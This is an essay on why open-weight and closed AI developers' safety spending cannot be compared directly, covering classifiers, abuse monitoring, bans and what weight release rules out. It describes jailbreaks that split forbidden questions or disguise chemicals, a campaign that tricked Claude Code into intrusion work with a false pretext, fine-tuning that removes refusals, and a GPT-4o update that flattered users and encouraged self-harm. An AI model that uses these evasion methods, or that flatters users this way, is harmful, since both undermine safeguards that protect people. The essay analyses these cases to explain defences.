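# Why the safety budgets of open-weight and closed AI developers cannot be compared directly

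## What is being compared, and why the comparison is made

AI companies devote some of their money, staff and computing power to keeping their models from doing harm, and outsiders often judge a company by the size of that share. Such comparisons are harder when companies release their models differently. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their main models on machines they control and sell access to them, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, in China, publish models for anyone to download. A company that sells access has to police its service every day, and it counts much of that work as safety. Developers that publish their models cannot police the copies on other people's machines, so they may have fewer safety staff because they have less of this work to do, because they invest too little, or both.

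### Who holds the weights

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine its output for a given input. Closed developers keep the weights of their main models private, while open-weight developers post them for download. People often call open-weight developers "open source", usually wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence written for governments, notes that most of them publish the weights but withhold the training code and data.

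Someone who uses a hosted service has no access to the model's weights. She types into an app, or her software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on the company's machines. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, but the altered model stays on the company's machines. A user can try to get round the model's refusals with a cleverly worded prompt, but she cannot remove the filters that screen what goes in and out. The company can check her requests for signs of abuse, ask who she is and close her account. It can also replace the model for everybody at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers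 found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can, given enough hardware, run the model with no connection to its developer and without any filter that came with it. They can also train it on harmful examples until it stops refusing, which is one form of what researchers call tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training will undo the safeguards of any model, and people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards deliberately disabled. The developer cannot take the downloaded files back. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from the sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI cannot do with it what it did with GPT-4o. The same freedom has benefits, since a hospital can keep patient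 records on its own computers and an independent researcher can study a strong model from the inside.

Comparing safety budgets requires separating three arrangements. The first is closed hosting, where the developer keeps the weights and runs the model itself, as Anthropic does with Claude. The second is open release without hosting, as when a university laboratory uploads a model and runs no service for it. The laboratory must do most of what it can for safety before the upload, because nobody has to switch to a corrected version it publishes later. The third is open release alongside the developer's own hosted service. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish weights and also run models for users who never download anything. Such a company has the powers of a closed developer over requests that reach machines it controls, but only about as much power as the university laboratory over everyone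 else's copies.

An open-weight developer may also run a very large service, so publishing its weights does not free it from all the costs of running one.

Other organisations host these models too. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief on Chinese open-weight developers, cites a count of at least 72 local government agencies in China that had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems by March 2025. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere. If anyone monitors those systems for abuse, it is probably the agency or the cloud company, and the cost then appears in its accounts rather than DeepSeek's.

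### What people count as safety, and why they count it

A safety budget is the money and computing power that a developer spends on safety over some period. A safety headcount is the number of people the developer employs on that work. A safety share is either of these figures divided by a wider total, such as all staff or all computing power.

All three depend on which activities count as safety. Misuse prevention aims to stop people from using a model for fraud, hacking or weapons. Alignment research is about making models pursue what people intend, including models more capable than the people supervising them. Content moderation controls what a service shows its users, security protects against intruders and theft, and governance covers risk assessments, internal rules and release decisions. Some of these depend on hosting much more than others. A developer can do alignment research without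 serving any customers, but it has little day-to-day content moderation to do unless it runs a service. Security needs also differ, because an open-weight developer has to guard its weights only until it releases them, while a closed developer pays to guard them for as long as the model is worth stealing.

People compare developers by these totals largely because little else is public. In March 2026 a columnist asked the leading companies for their safety staffing and got no figures, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai counted broadly, including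 people with vague job titles, temporary fellows and even people who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the figure too low, though none of them supplied a better one. Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its main teams.

The idea behind such counts is sensible. Any company can publish a safety policy cheaply, but salaries and chips cost money, so a company's spending is some evidence of what it values. Five US senators reasoned similarly in a letter (US Senate, 2024) that asked OpenAI whether it would keep a promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research, and if not, what the percentage was.

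Developers have begun to publish figures of their own. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to follow how laboratories divide their computing power. Anthropic put safety work at about 6 per cent of its research and development compute for the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. A month before that proposal, OpenAI had reported a compute overhead of about 20 per cent for its new safety monitoring, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. These figures do not show that OpenAI does three times as much for safety, even though both companies are closed developers, because Anthropic's figure is a share of research and development compute and OpenAI's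 is the extra computing that monitoring requires.

### Two proposals for a fixed share

The 20 per cent that the senators had in mind dates from July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this work 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date", spread over the next four years. It described the team's work as additional to its existing work on misuse, disinformation, bias and the safety of current products. The promise therefore covered only part of OpenAI's safety work, and it was a share of a fixed amount of compute.

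The second limit matters because OpenAI's spending on computing power is growing quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year. If computing power grew at the same rate, it would be 27 times larger after three years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be roughly 0.7 per cent of the new total. Many people, however, understood the promise to mean a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would ever have.

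OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when it was less than a year old, and moved the remaining 25 or so people to other work. Both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned shortly before. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They told him that the team never received anything near the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the last. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team very little computing power in 2024 and still claimed to be on schedule.

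OpenAI's account was different. In its reply to the senators, described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), it said it was upholding the promise over multiple years. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the commitment in a post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. He promised at least 20 per cent of "the computing resources" for safety efforts "across the entire company". In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI had also expected many teams to contribute, but it had tied their contributions to the alignment of superintelligence. Altman's wording could cover almost any safety work, including work that OpenAI had described a year earlier as separate. It also omits the earlier reference to compute secured to date, which makes it less clear what the 20 per cent is a share of.

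The other proposal came from outside the companies. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The aim was to make funding for safety comparable with funding for capabilities, and the paper cited estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety. Its list of what the money should pay for includes honest behaviour under oversight, reliability in unfamiliar situations, ways of understanding a model's inner workings, tests for dangerous capabilities, and tools for defending society against AI-enabled attacks.

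An open-weight developer could do everything on the list, because none of it requires a hosted service. A research budget also leaves out most of the cost of running such a service, so a target of a third of research and development spending would be about as demanding for a developer that publishes its weights as for one that sells access. A target based on a share of all staff would be easier for a closed developer to meet, because the people who review its abuse reports count towards its safety total. Anthropic's 6 per cent is well below a third, but the comparison is weak because the figure covers one week, measures computing power without salaries, and relies on the company's own classification of its work.

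*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. Gan, an economist, asks where extra computing power for safety would come from. In his model, it can come from capability research or from the machines that serve customers. A developer that publishes weights and hosts nothing could take it only from capability research, so the same minimum would affect it differently than a developer that serves customers.

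### The question

If an open-weight developer spends a smaller share of its budget on safety than a closed developer, it may be neglecting safety, or it may not have some of the costs that the closed developer must bear.

Suppose two developers have 1,000 staff each. The closed developer employs 50 people on pre-release safety work (filtering training data, safety training, testing and the release decision) and another 70 on service-side safeguards, the monitoring and enforcement around its hosted model. Its safety share is 12 per cent. The open-weight developer hosts nothing and also employs 50 people on pre-release work, so its share is 5 per cent. Both developers have the same number of people on the work that both can do. If the 70 service staff are excluded from both the closed developer's safety total and its workforce, its share drops to 5.4 per cent.

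If the open-weight developer's team had only 20 people, a share of 2 per cent, it would be 100 people smaller than its rival's. Seventy of those 100 would be doing work that the open-weight developer cannot do because it runs no service, and the other 30 are people it could have hired but did not. An outsider who sees only 12 per cent and 2 per cent cannot work out that split. Even the case with 50 people on each side is less reassuring than it looks, because a developer that cannot correct a release afterwards may need to do more beforehand. If the open-weight developer also runs a popular chatbot, it does have a service to work on, which removes part of its excuse for the smaller team.

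### Spending, effort, protection and residual risk

Much of the confusion comes from treating four quantities as one. Spending is what a developer pays in wages, chips and contracts. Effort is the work this money buys. The same test costs more where engineers earn more, and a team without enough computing power may draw full salaries and get little done. Protection is how much the finished safeguards make harm rarer or harder to cause, compared with having no safeguards. Residual risk is the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place.

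How much a developer spends on safety is a poor guide to how well its model is protected. Casper and colleagues describe a method for filtering dangerous material out of training data that used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. They count it among several methods that substantially reduced what models knew about biological threats, but they also report a filtering attempt on gpt-oss that researchers judged ineffective. Protection also depends on where the model runs. A classifier that blocks dangerous answers may work very well on a company's own service, but it has no effect on a downloaded copy that a user runs without it.

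More protection can even coincide with more residual risk, because residual risk also depends on how dangerous the model was to begin with. Gan's model illustrates this by applying the same limit on how much service customers may lose to safety research in two hypothetical worlds. In the first, the research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent under unrestrained development to 51 per cent. In the second, it lowers the probability from 25 per cent to 14 per cent. Safety work removes 24 percentage points of risk in the more dangerous world and 11 in the other, yet the more dangerous world still ends up with over three times the risk. These figures come from a stylised calculation and should not be read as forecasts, but the same arithmetic applies to developers. A closed developer with a very capable model could have the larger safety staff, achieve more protection with it,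 and still leave more risk than an open-weight developer whose model can do little harm. If the open-weight developer's model were equally capable, its small safety staff would be much harder to excuse.

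## What a closed developer's safety total pays for

The closed developer in the example above had 70 people working on service-side safeguards. Some build classifiers that check requests and answers. Others monitor for patterns of abuse across many conversations. Account enforcement staff decide who may keep using the service, and incident responders deal with serious attacks once someone has noticed them. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, so the examples below draw heavily on that company, and its competitors may organise the same work differently.

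### Checking requests and answers as they happen

If a user asks a hosted model for help making a nerve agent, the model will probably refuse because of its safety training. The user may then try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around that training. Classifiers exist largely to catch such attempts. A classifier is usually a second, smaller model that reads the conversation and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained for the job. Anthropic can run several at once, each checking for a different kind of harm.

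Anthropic's best-documented classifiers deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain how the company builds them in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Staff first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. It allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests then writes examples of allowed and forbidden questions and answers. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and disguises some with known jailbreak techniques, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. If a new threat appears, staff can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

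In the 2025 design, one classifier checked the user's request and another scored the answer as the model produced it. If the score crossed a threshold, the service cut the answer off. Even this simple step needs testing. During Anthropic's trials, a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one tester's apparent success depended on that fault.

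Attackers then found ways to exploit the separation between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a forbidden question into pieces and scattered them through a block of computer code, or told the model to call chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked harmless by itself. The 2026 design therefore reads the request and the answer together, in two stages. Every exchange first goes through a probe, a small calculation on numbers the model already computes as it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, the service passes the exchange to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the service stops the answer.

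Anthropic ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal.

The classifiers run automatically while the user waits, but people write the constitution, set the thresholds and try to break the system before attackers do. Computing costs grow with traffic, while the amount of staff work depends more on how inventive attackers are and what the model can do. For example, a model too weak to help with weapons doesn't need a weapons classifier.

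### What the classifiers cost

Anthropic reports that the overhead of its classifiers has fallen from 23.7 per cent of inference compute, the computing power used to answer requests, to about 1 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues reported the 23.7 per cent, along with a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals across a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. Both figures are for an improved version, which blocked 95 per cent of automated attacks, compared with 14 per cent for a model without classifiers. The much-quoted 3,000 hours of human red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) went into an earlier prototype, which refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues' average estimate of the time spent is 4,720 hours, by about 183 active participants. No report showed a participant getting answers to all ten target questions in even half the detail that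 an unguarded model would give. But no company could sell a service that refused almost half its customers' requests, and the version with an acceptable refusal rate had not been through the same human testing.

The 1 per cent figure comes from the announcement of the 2026 system, where Anthropic estimated how much the system would add to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of serving a cheaper model. Cunningham and colleagues compared the system with the previous generation of classifiers and found that the final version needed 3.5 per cent as much computing power. Since the 2025 overhead was 23.7 per cent, the new system would add about 0.8 per cent to inference compute, which fits Anthropic's rounded figure. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts.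 They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

On an illustrative inference bill of 100 million dollars, the 2025 classifiers would cost 23.7 million dollars and the 2026 system about 1 million. The table shows the stages in between. Its cost column multiplies the relative costs from Cunningham and colleagues by the 2025 overhead. The results are approximate because the versions guarded different models.

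| System | Compute relative to previous generation | Cost on a $100 million inference bill | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | $23.7 million | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | $35.6 million | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | $6.6 million | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
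| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | $0.8 million | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A developer that replaced the 2025 system with the 2026 one would cut this part of its safety spending by about 96 per cent. It would then seem to have almost abandoned weapons safeguards in a ranking by spending, even though testers found fewer ways to get past the cheaper system.

The evidence that protection held is stronger than the evidence that it improved. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found three or four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. Even at that rate, they would have about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none, if vulnerabilities occur independently. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds of testing. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks (ones that work on most harmful questions in a field) for the two-stage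 system without a probe, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 per cent in 2025 to the new rate of 0.05 per cent. Compared with the previous-generation system in the table, which refused 0.073 per cent of live requests, the drop is about a third.

Most of the saving in compute came before Anthropic added the probe. The company built its two classifiers from newer models, ran them more efficiently and sent only about a tenth of traffic to the larger one. The smaller one still processed all traffic and accounted for about 77 per cent of that system's compute. Replacing it with the probe removed most of the remaining compute, because a probe reuses calculations that the main model has already done. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham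 and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate model would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

### Looking for patterns of abuse

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss someone who spreads a harmful project over hundreds of them. Abuse monitoring looks for such people. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), where the company reports on its safeguards, describes several sources of leads. The Threat Intelligence team compares patterns of use with outside information about known attackers. Other staff watch public forums, and an outside vendor sends alerts about abuse. Users can also send reports, and security researchers can earn rewards for finding weaknesses.

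When a user uploads an image, software computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, and compares it with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Anthropic reports matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that passes reports to the police. A classifier on Claude's own website also scans for uncatalogued abusive images.

OpenAI has similar layers. OpenAI (2025) lists hash-matching, blocklists and automated systems among its guardrails. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company combines automated tools with human review. The company also receives complaints about content from users and from "trusted flaggers", organisations with official status under EU law. Some complaints concern nothing illegal or forbidden, but OpenAI still has to review them before closing them without action.

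Automated scanning costs more as traffic grows, while investigators' workload depends on how many serious attackers there are and how well they hide. A month with few investigations could mean that few people are abusing the service or that the monitoring is missing them.

Even a closed developer does not police all use of its models. Anthropic also sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and says these partners run their own screening for child-abuse material. The cost of that screening appears in the partners' accounts, as it probably does when a cloud company hosts DeepSeek's models.

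### Closing accounts

Monitoring leads to enforcement when the company connects a violation to an account. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes the usual progression. If a filter repeatedly blocks someone's requests, the company may mark the user as high-risk, then warn them, temporarily limit their access or ban them. Anthropic can also alter requests automatically, issue strikes, remove content and, in serious cases, suspend or ban accounts. If it sees signs that a user is under 18, it disables the account and offers an age check through Yoti, an outside verification company.

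Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. The table lists these figures beside those for earlier half-years.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
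| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The 2026 total works out at about 63,000 bans a day, so software must make almost all of these decisions. The total is more than 16 times the 690,000 accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2025, but abuse may have grown much less than that. The number of users may have risen, detection may have become stricter, and one person can open many accounts. The stated grounds for action are also wider. In early 2025 Anthropic referred only to its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. It now also names its commercial and consumer terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 11.4 million involved hacking or weapons and how many involved customers in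 countries it does not serve.

Appeals need more individual attention than bans. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals, the work would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 37 people working full time for six months. Anthropic does not publish how it handles appeals, and it would need far fewer people if software settles most of them. A company that wrongly banned many users would receive more appeals and need more reviewers, so its mistakes would make it appear to employ more people on safety.

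In early 2026, the number of bans Anthropic overturned was about 11 per cent of the number of appeals it received. The figure was about 3 per cent in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans and received 52,000 appeals, and about 4 per cent in late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The increase could mean that more of the recent bans were mistakes, or that reviewers had become more lenient.

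Child-safety reports are the only enforcement figure that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish for the same half-year. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matches, 2,018 came from the classifier for uncatalogued images, and 193 concerned other harms such as grooming. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the same six months, covering 126,226 pieces of content. It gives no total for banned accounts or appeals, so the two companies' enforcement cannot be compared much further.

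OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's, but the gap is a poor measure of how hard either company works. OpenAI said in an earlier child-safety report that it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that it counts follow-up reports too. The products also differ. OpenAI offered a video generator, Sora, in 2025, while Anthropic says Claude does not produce images or video of people. OpenAI warns in its EU letter that such data may not be comparable across services. In the EU figures, it counts two actions on one piece of content separately and includes warnings under suspensions.

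### An espionage campaign, from detection to bans

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a group that the company labelled GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

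The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. They also built software that divided each break-in into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and passed them to Claude one at a time. Each job looked reasonable by itself, so safeguards that examined single requests had little to detect. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the use of a stolen password.

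Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It reports that at the attack's peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate no human hacker could match. The Threat Intelligence team then spent ten days working out how far the operation extended, using Claude to go through the large amounts of data. The team banned accounts as it identified them, and Anthropic notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and coordinated with the authorities.

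After the bans, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks, began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier, and published its account of the campaign on 13 November. These steps are also part of incident response, since a banned group can return with new accounts.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which does not say how many people worked on the case or how long the group had been active before anyone noticed. The attackers had already succeeded against some targets, so monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it. Anthropic could detect the group only because it could see the requests, which no developer could have seen if the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines.

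The cost of a case like this depends little on overall traffic. One skilled group can occupy specialists for ten days while millions of ordinary users need no attention. The model's ability matters too, because a weaker model could not have carried out most of an intrusion and would have been less useful to such a group. The caseload has probably grown since. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, tags 37 groups under a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, though the tags don't show how serious each case was or how much work it took.

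Some of the cost comes from preparing for incidents, whether or not any occur. Anthropic's employees can report potentially harmful uses of its services through an emergency alerting system. The company also has protocols for publicly reported acts of violence or terrorism, which call for staff to check for harmful Claude output connected with the event and follow the news for details such as the perpetrator's identity. A company has to train people for this work and keep them available.

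### Costs that grow with use and costs that do not

Some service-side costs rise with traffic. The second-stage classifier processes 5.5 per cent of all exchanges, so its workload grows as total traffic does, and the hash-matching software checks every uploaded image. Appeals, age checks and police requests depend more on the number of users. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for account data without content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests.

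Building a safeguard costs about the same however many people use the model. Staff have to write the constitution, generate the training examples, set the thresholds and organise the red-teaming. They can reuse much of this for the next model, but they have to fit the probe to each model because it uses that model's internal numbers. The bounties for the 2025 prototype came to $95,000, and salaries probably cost far more. The 2026 paper has 29 authors, although many probably spent only part of their time on it.

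Suppose building and testing safeguards costs a developer 5 million dollars a year, and running them adds 1 per cent to its inference bill. On an inference bill of 10 million dollars, the safeguards cost 5.1 million, or 51 per cent of the bill. That share falls to 6 per cent on a bill of 100 million dollars and 1.5 per cent on a bill of 1 billion. Every request gets the same protection in all three cases, so comparing these percentages would make the developer with the smallest bill look by far the most committed to safety.

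Between the 2025 and 2026 classifiers, Anthropic's overhead fell from 23.7 per cent to 1 per cent, which also changed what makes up the cost. For a large service, most of the cost at 23.7 per cent is computing power, but at 1 per cent the salaries of the people who design and test the system matter much more. An outsider who tracked computing power would see a steep cut, while one who counted staff might see no change. Since Anthropic's overhead fell this far in about a year, the 20 per cent that OpenAI reported for its new safety monitoring may fall too.

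A developer can go for months without a serious attack and then need several specialists at once to investigate one, so its spending on investigations in one quarter is a poor guide to what it normally spends.

### Work the business would need anyway

A company that cared only about its customers and the law would still do some of this work. Any business that sells subscriptions online has to close accounts opened with stolen cards. Anthropic also has to enforce its rules on which countries it serves, and its total may count bans for breaking those rules together with bans for attempted cybercrime. The EU's Digital Services Act requires both companies to report on their content moderation, and US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know of. Staff who answer police requests are doing legal work as much as safety work.

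Other safeguards help sell the product. Customers dislike pointless refusals, so a more accurate classifier benefits both them and the public. Anthropic's tools also look for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take over a customer's AI system. Security professionals can apply through its Cyber Verification Program to use some models for legitimate work that the safeguards would otherwise block. These checks reduce misuse and let Anthropic serve customers it would have to turn away without them.

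The weapons classifiers are harder to explain as ordinary business. In 2025 they increased the computing needed for each answer by almost a quarter and refused some harmless requests, and very few paying customers would have noticed if they were missing. The motives are still mixed, because a company may fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and the law now covers some of the same dangers. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers weapons and cyberattacks among other dangers, to meet its obligations under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI.

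A developer could reasonably count all of this as safety, or only the part that goes beyond what the law and its customers require. Suppose 30 of the 70 service staff in the earlier example handled payment fraud, country-specific rules and legal requests. The narrower definition would reduce the closed developer's safety share from 12 to 9 per cent without changing anyone's job.

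## Which of that work remains possible once weights are released

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot filter, monitor or stop what people do with their own copies. If the developer hosts nothing, open release more or less rules out service-side safeguards. DeepSeek and Alibaba can still use them because they also run services of their own. Other companies that host the same models can protect their services too, though the developer usually cannot make them do it.

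### Who can run each safeguard

In a closed service, one company usually trains the model and runs it for customers. Open release can divide that work among strangers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it for others, the user who sends requests, and the person who fine-tunes it. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights onto her own computer can be deployer, user and fine-tuner at once, in which case only she can decide whether any safeguards run.

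The table shows who can operate the four service-side safeguards in each place where an open-weight model may run.

| Safeguard | Downloaded copies | Developer's own service | Services run by other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Only if the person running the copy uses them | Yes | Yes, if the host installs them |
| Abuse monitoring | No | Yes | By the host, for requests it serves |
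| Account enforcement | No | Yes, but banned users can go elsewhere | By the host, for its own customers |
| Incident response | The developer can only warn people, stop downloads and offer a new version | Yes, including a full rollback | By the host, often after a warning from the developer |

On its own service, a developer can run a classifier on every request, and users cannot remove it. Another host can do the same, using a classifier that someone else built. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one from Alibaba's Qwen team that checks requests and answers in many languages. It can also check an answer while the main model is still writing it, which earlier open-source classifiers could not do. Someone with a private copy of the model can also run a classifier, but nobody can force them to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight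 AI systems* says publishing filters alongside weights is still of some use, because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and can be built into companies' products.

Abuse monitoring requires access to people's requests, and a private copy sends nothing back to the developer. Some offenders choose open models for this reason. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer models that run offline on their own devices. The developer can still look at what people publish. Casper notes that a search of Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" brings up some 7,000 models whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. Such a search shows which altered models are available, but not who uses them or for what. The developer can also see requests on its own service, and other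 companies that host the model can see their own customers' requests. But an attacker who spreads a project over several hosts may look harmless to each.

The developer and other hosts can still ban customers who use the model through an account. A ban is a weaker punishment when the weights are public, though, because the user can sign up with another host or download the model and run it without an account. The developer can ask people to identify themselves before they download the weights, but anyone who has the file can pass it on.

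A developer can also forbid certain uses in its licence, but it may have trouble enforcing the ban. After Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Meta's Llama models to develop AI tools, Meta said its policy did not allow this. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* reports that Meta did not answer when asked how, and how often, it enforced the policy. The article found no public case of enforcement. Meta may have acted privately, but it would first have had to learn of the misuse from someone else.

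When someone finds a fault after release, the developer can correct it immediately on its own service. Other hosts can also replace or withdraw the model for all their customers, but someone has to tell them about the fault, and each host decides for itself what to do. For downloaded copies, the UK AI Security Institute suggests halting downloads to slow the model's spread and offering a safer replacement. Neither step prevents people who already have the model from continuing to use it.

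According to Ansari, fine-tuning removes controls inside a model but can leave those on the surrounding platform in place. A host could therefore block requests for weapons even if the model it offers no longer refuses anything. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that the technology behind fifteen was already in commercial use. He judged them adequate only when the deployer cooperates and the user has limited skills, and he judged none adequate against a capable state running the model itself. These ratings are mostly his own judgement, though a second person checked seven of the twenty and agreed on five.

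### Two OpenAI releases in 2025

OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and launched the update despite the testers' doubts.

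Over the weekend staff monitored how people used the new version and what they said about it. By Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it adds to users' conversations. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

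Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could see how people were using the update, change the model's instructions for everyone, and replace the weights on its own machines. Hosting also helped spread the fault, since ChatGPT users received the update whether they wanted it or not. Someone running a downloaded model keeps the old version until they choose to replace it.

On 5 August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model is about 61 gibibytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary external drive, and runs on a single high-end graphics chip. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

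If gpt-oss had had the same fault as the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. It could not have repeated Sunday night's quick fix to the system prompt, because whoever runs gpt-oss can write their own. OpenAI would also have had much less evidence of the fault, since it does not see the conversations people have with their own copies. It therefore had to look for dangers before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might before deciding to release it.

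OpenAI also told companies that they might need to add their own safeguards to match those around the models it hosts. It called its document a model card, rather than the "system card" it publishes for hosted products, because other people would build and own the systems around gpt-oss and make their own decisions about safety.

### Why people can switch off a filter that comes with the weights

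A model's weights do nothing until a program loads them. The program turns the user's request into tokens, uses the weights to calculate the next token, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. If there is a filter, the same program normally runs it with a separate instruction.

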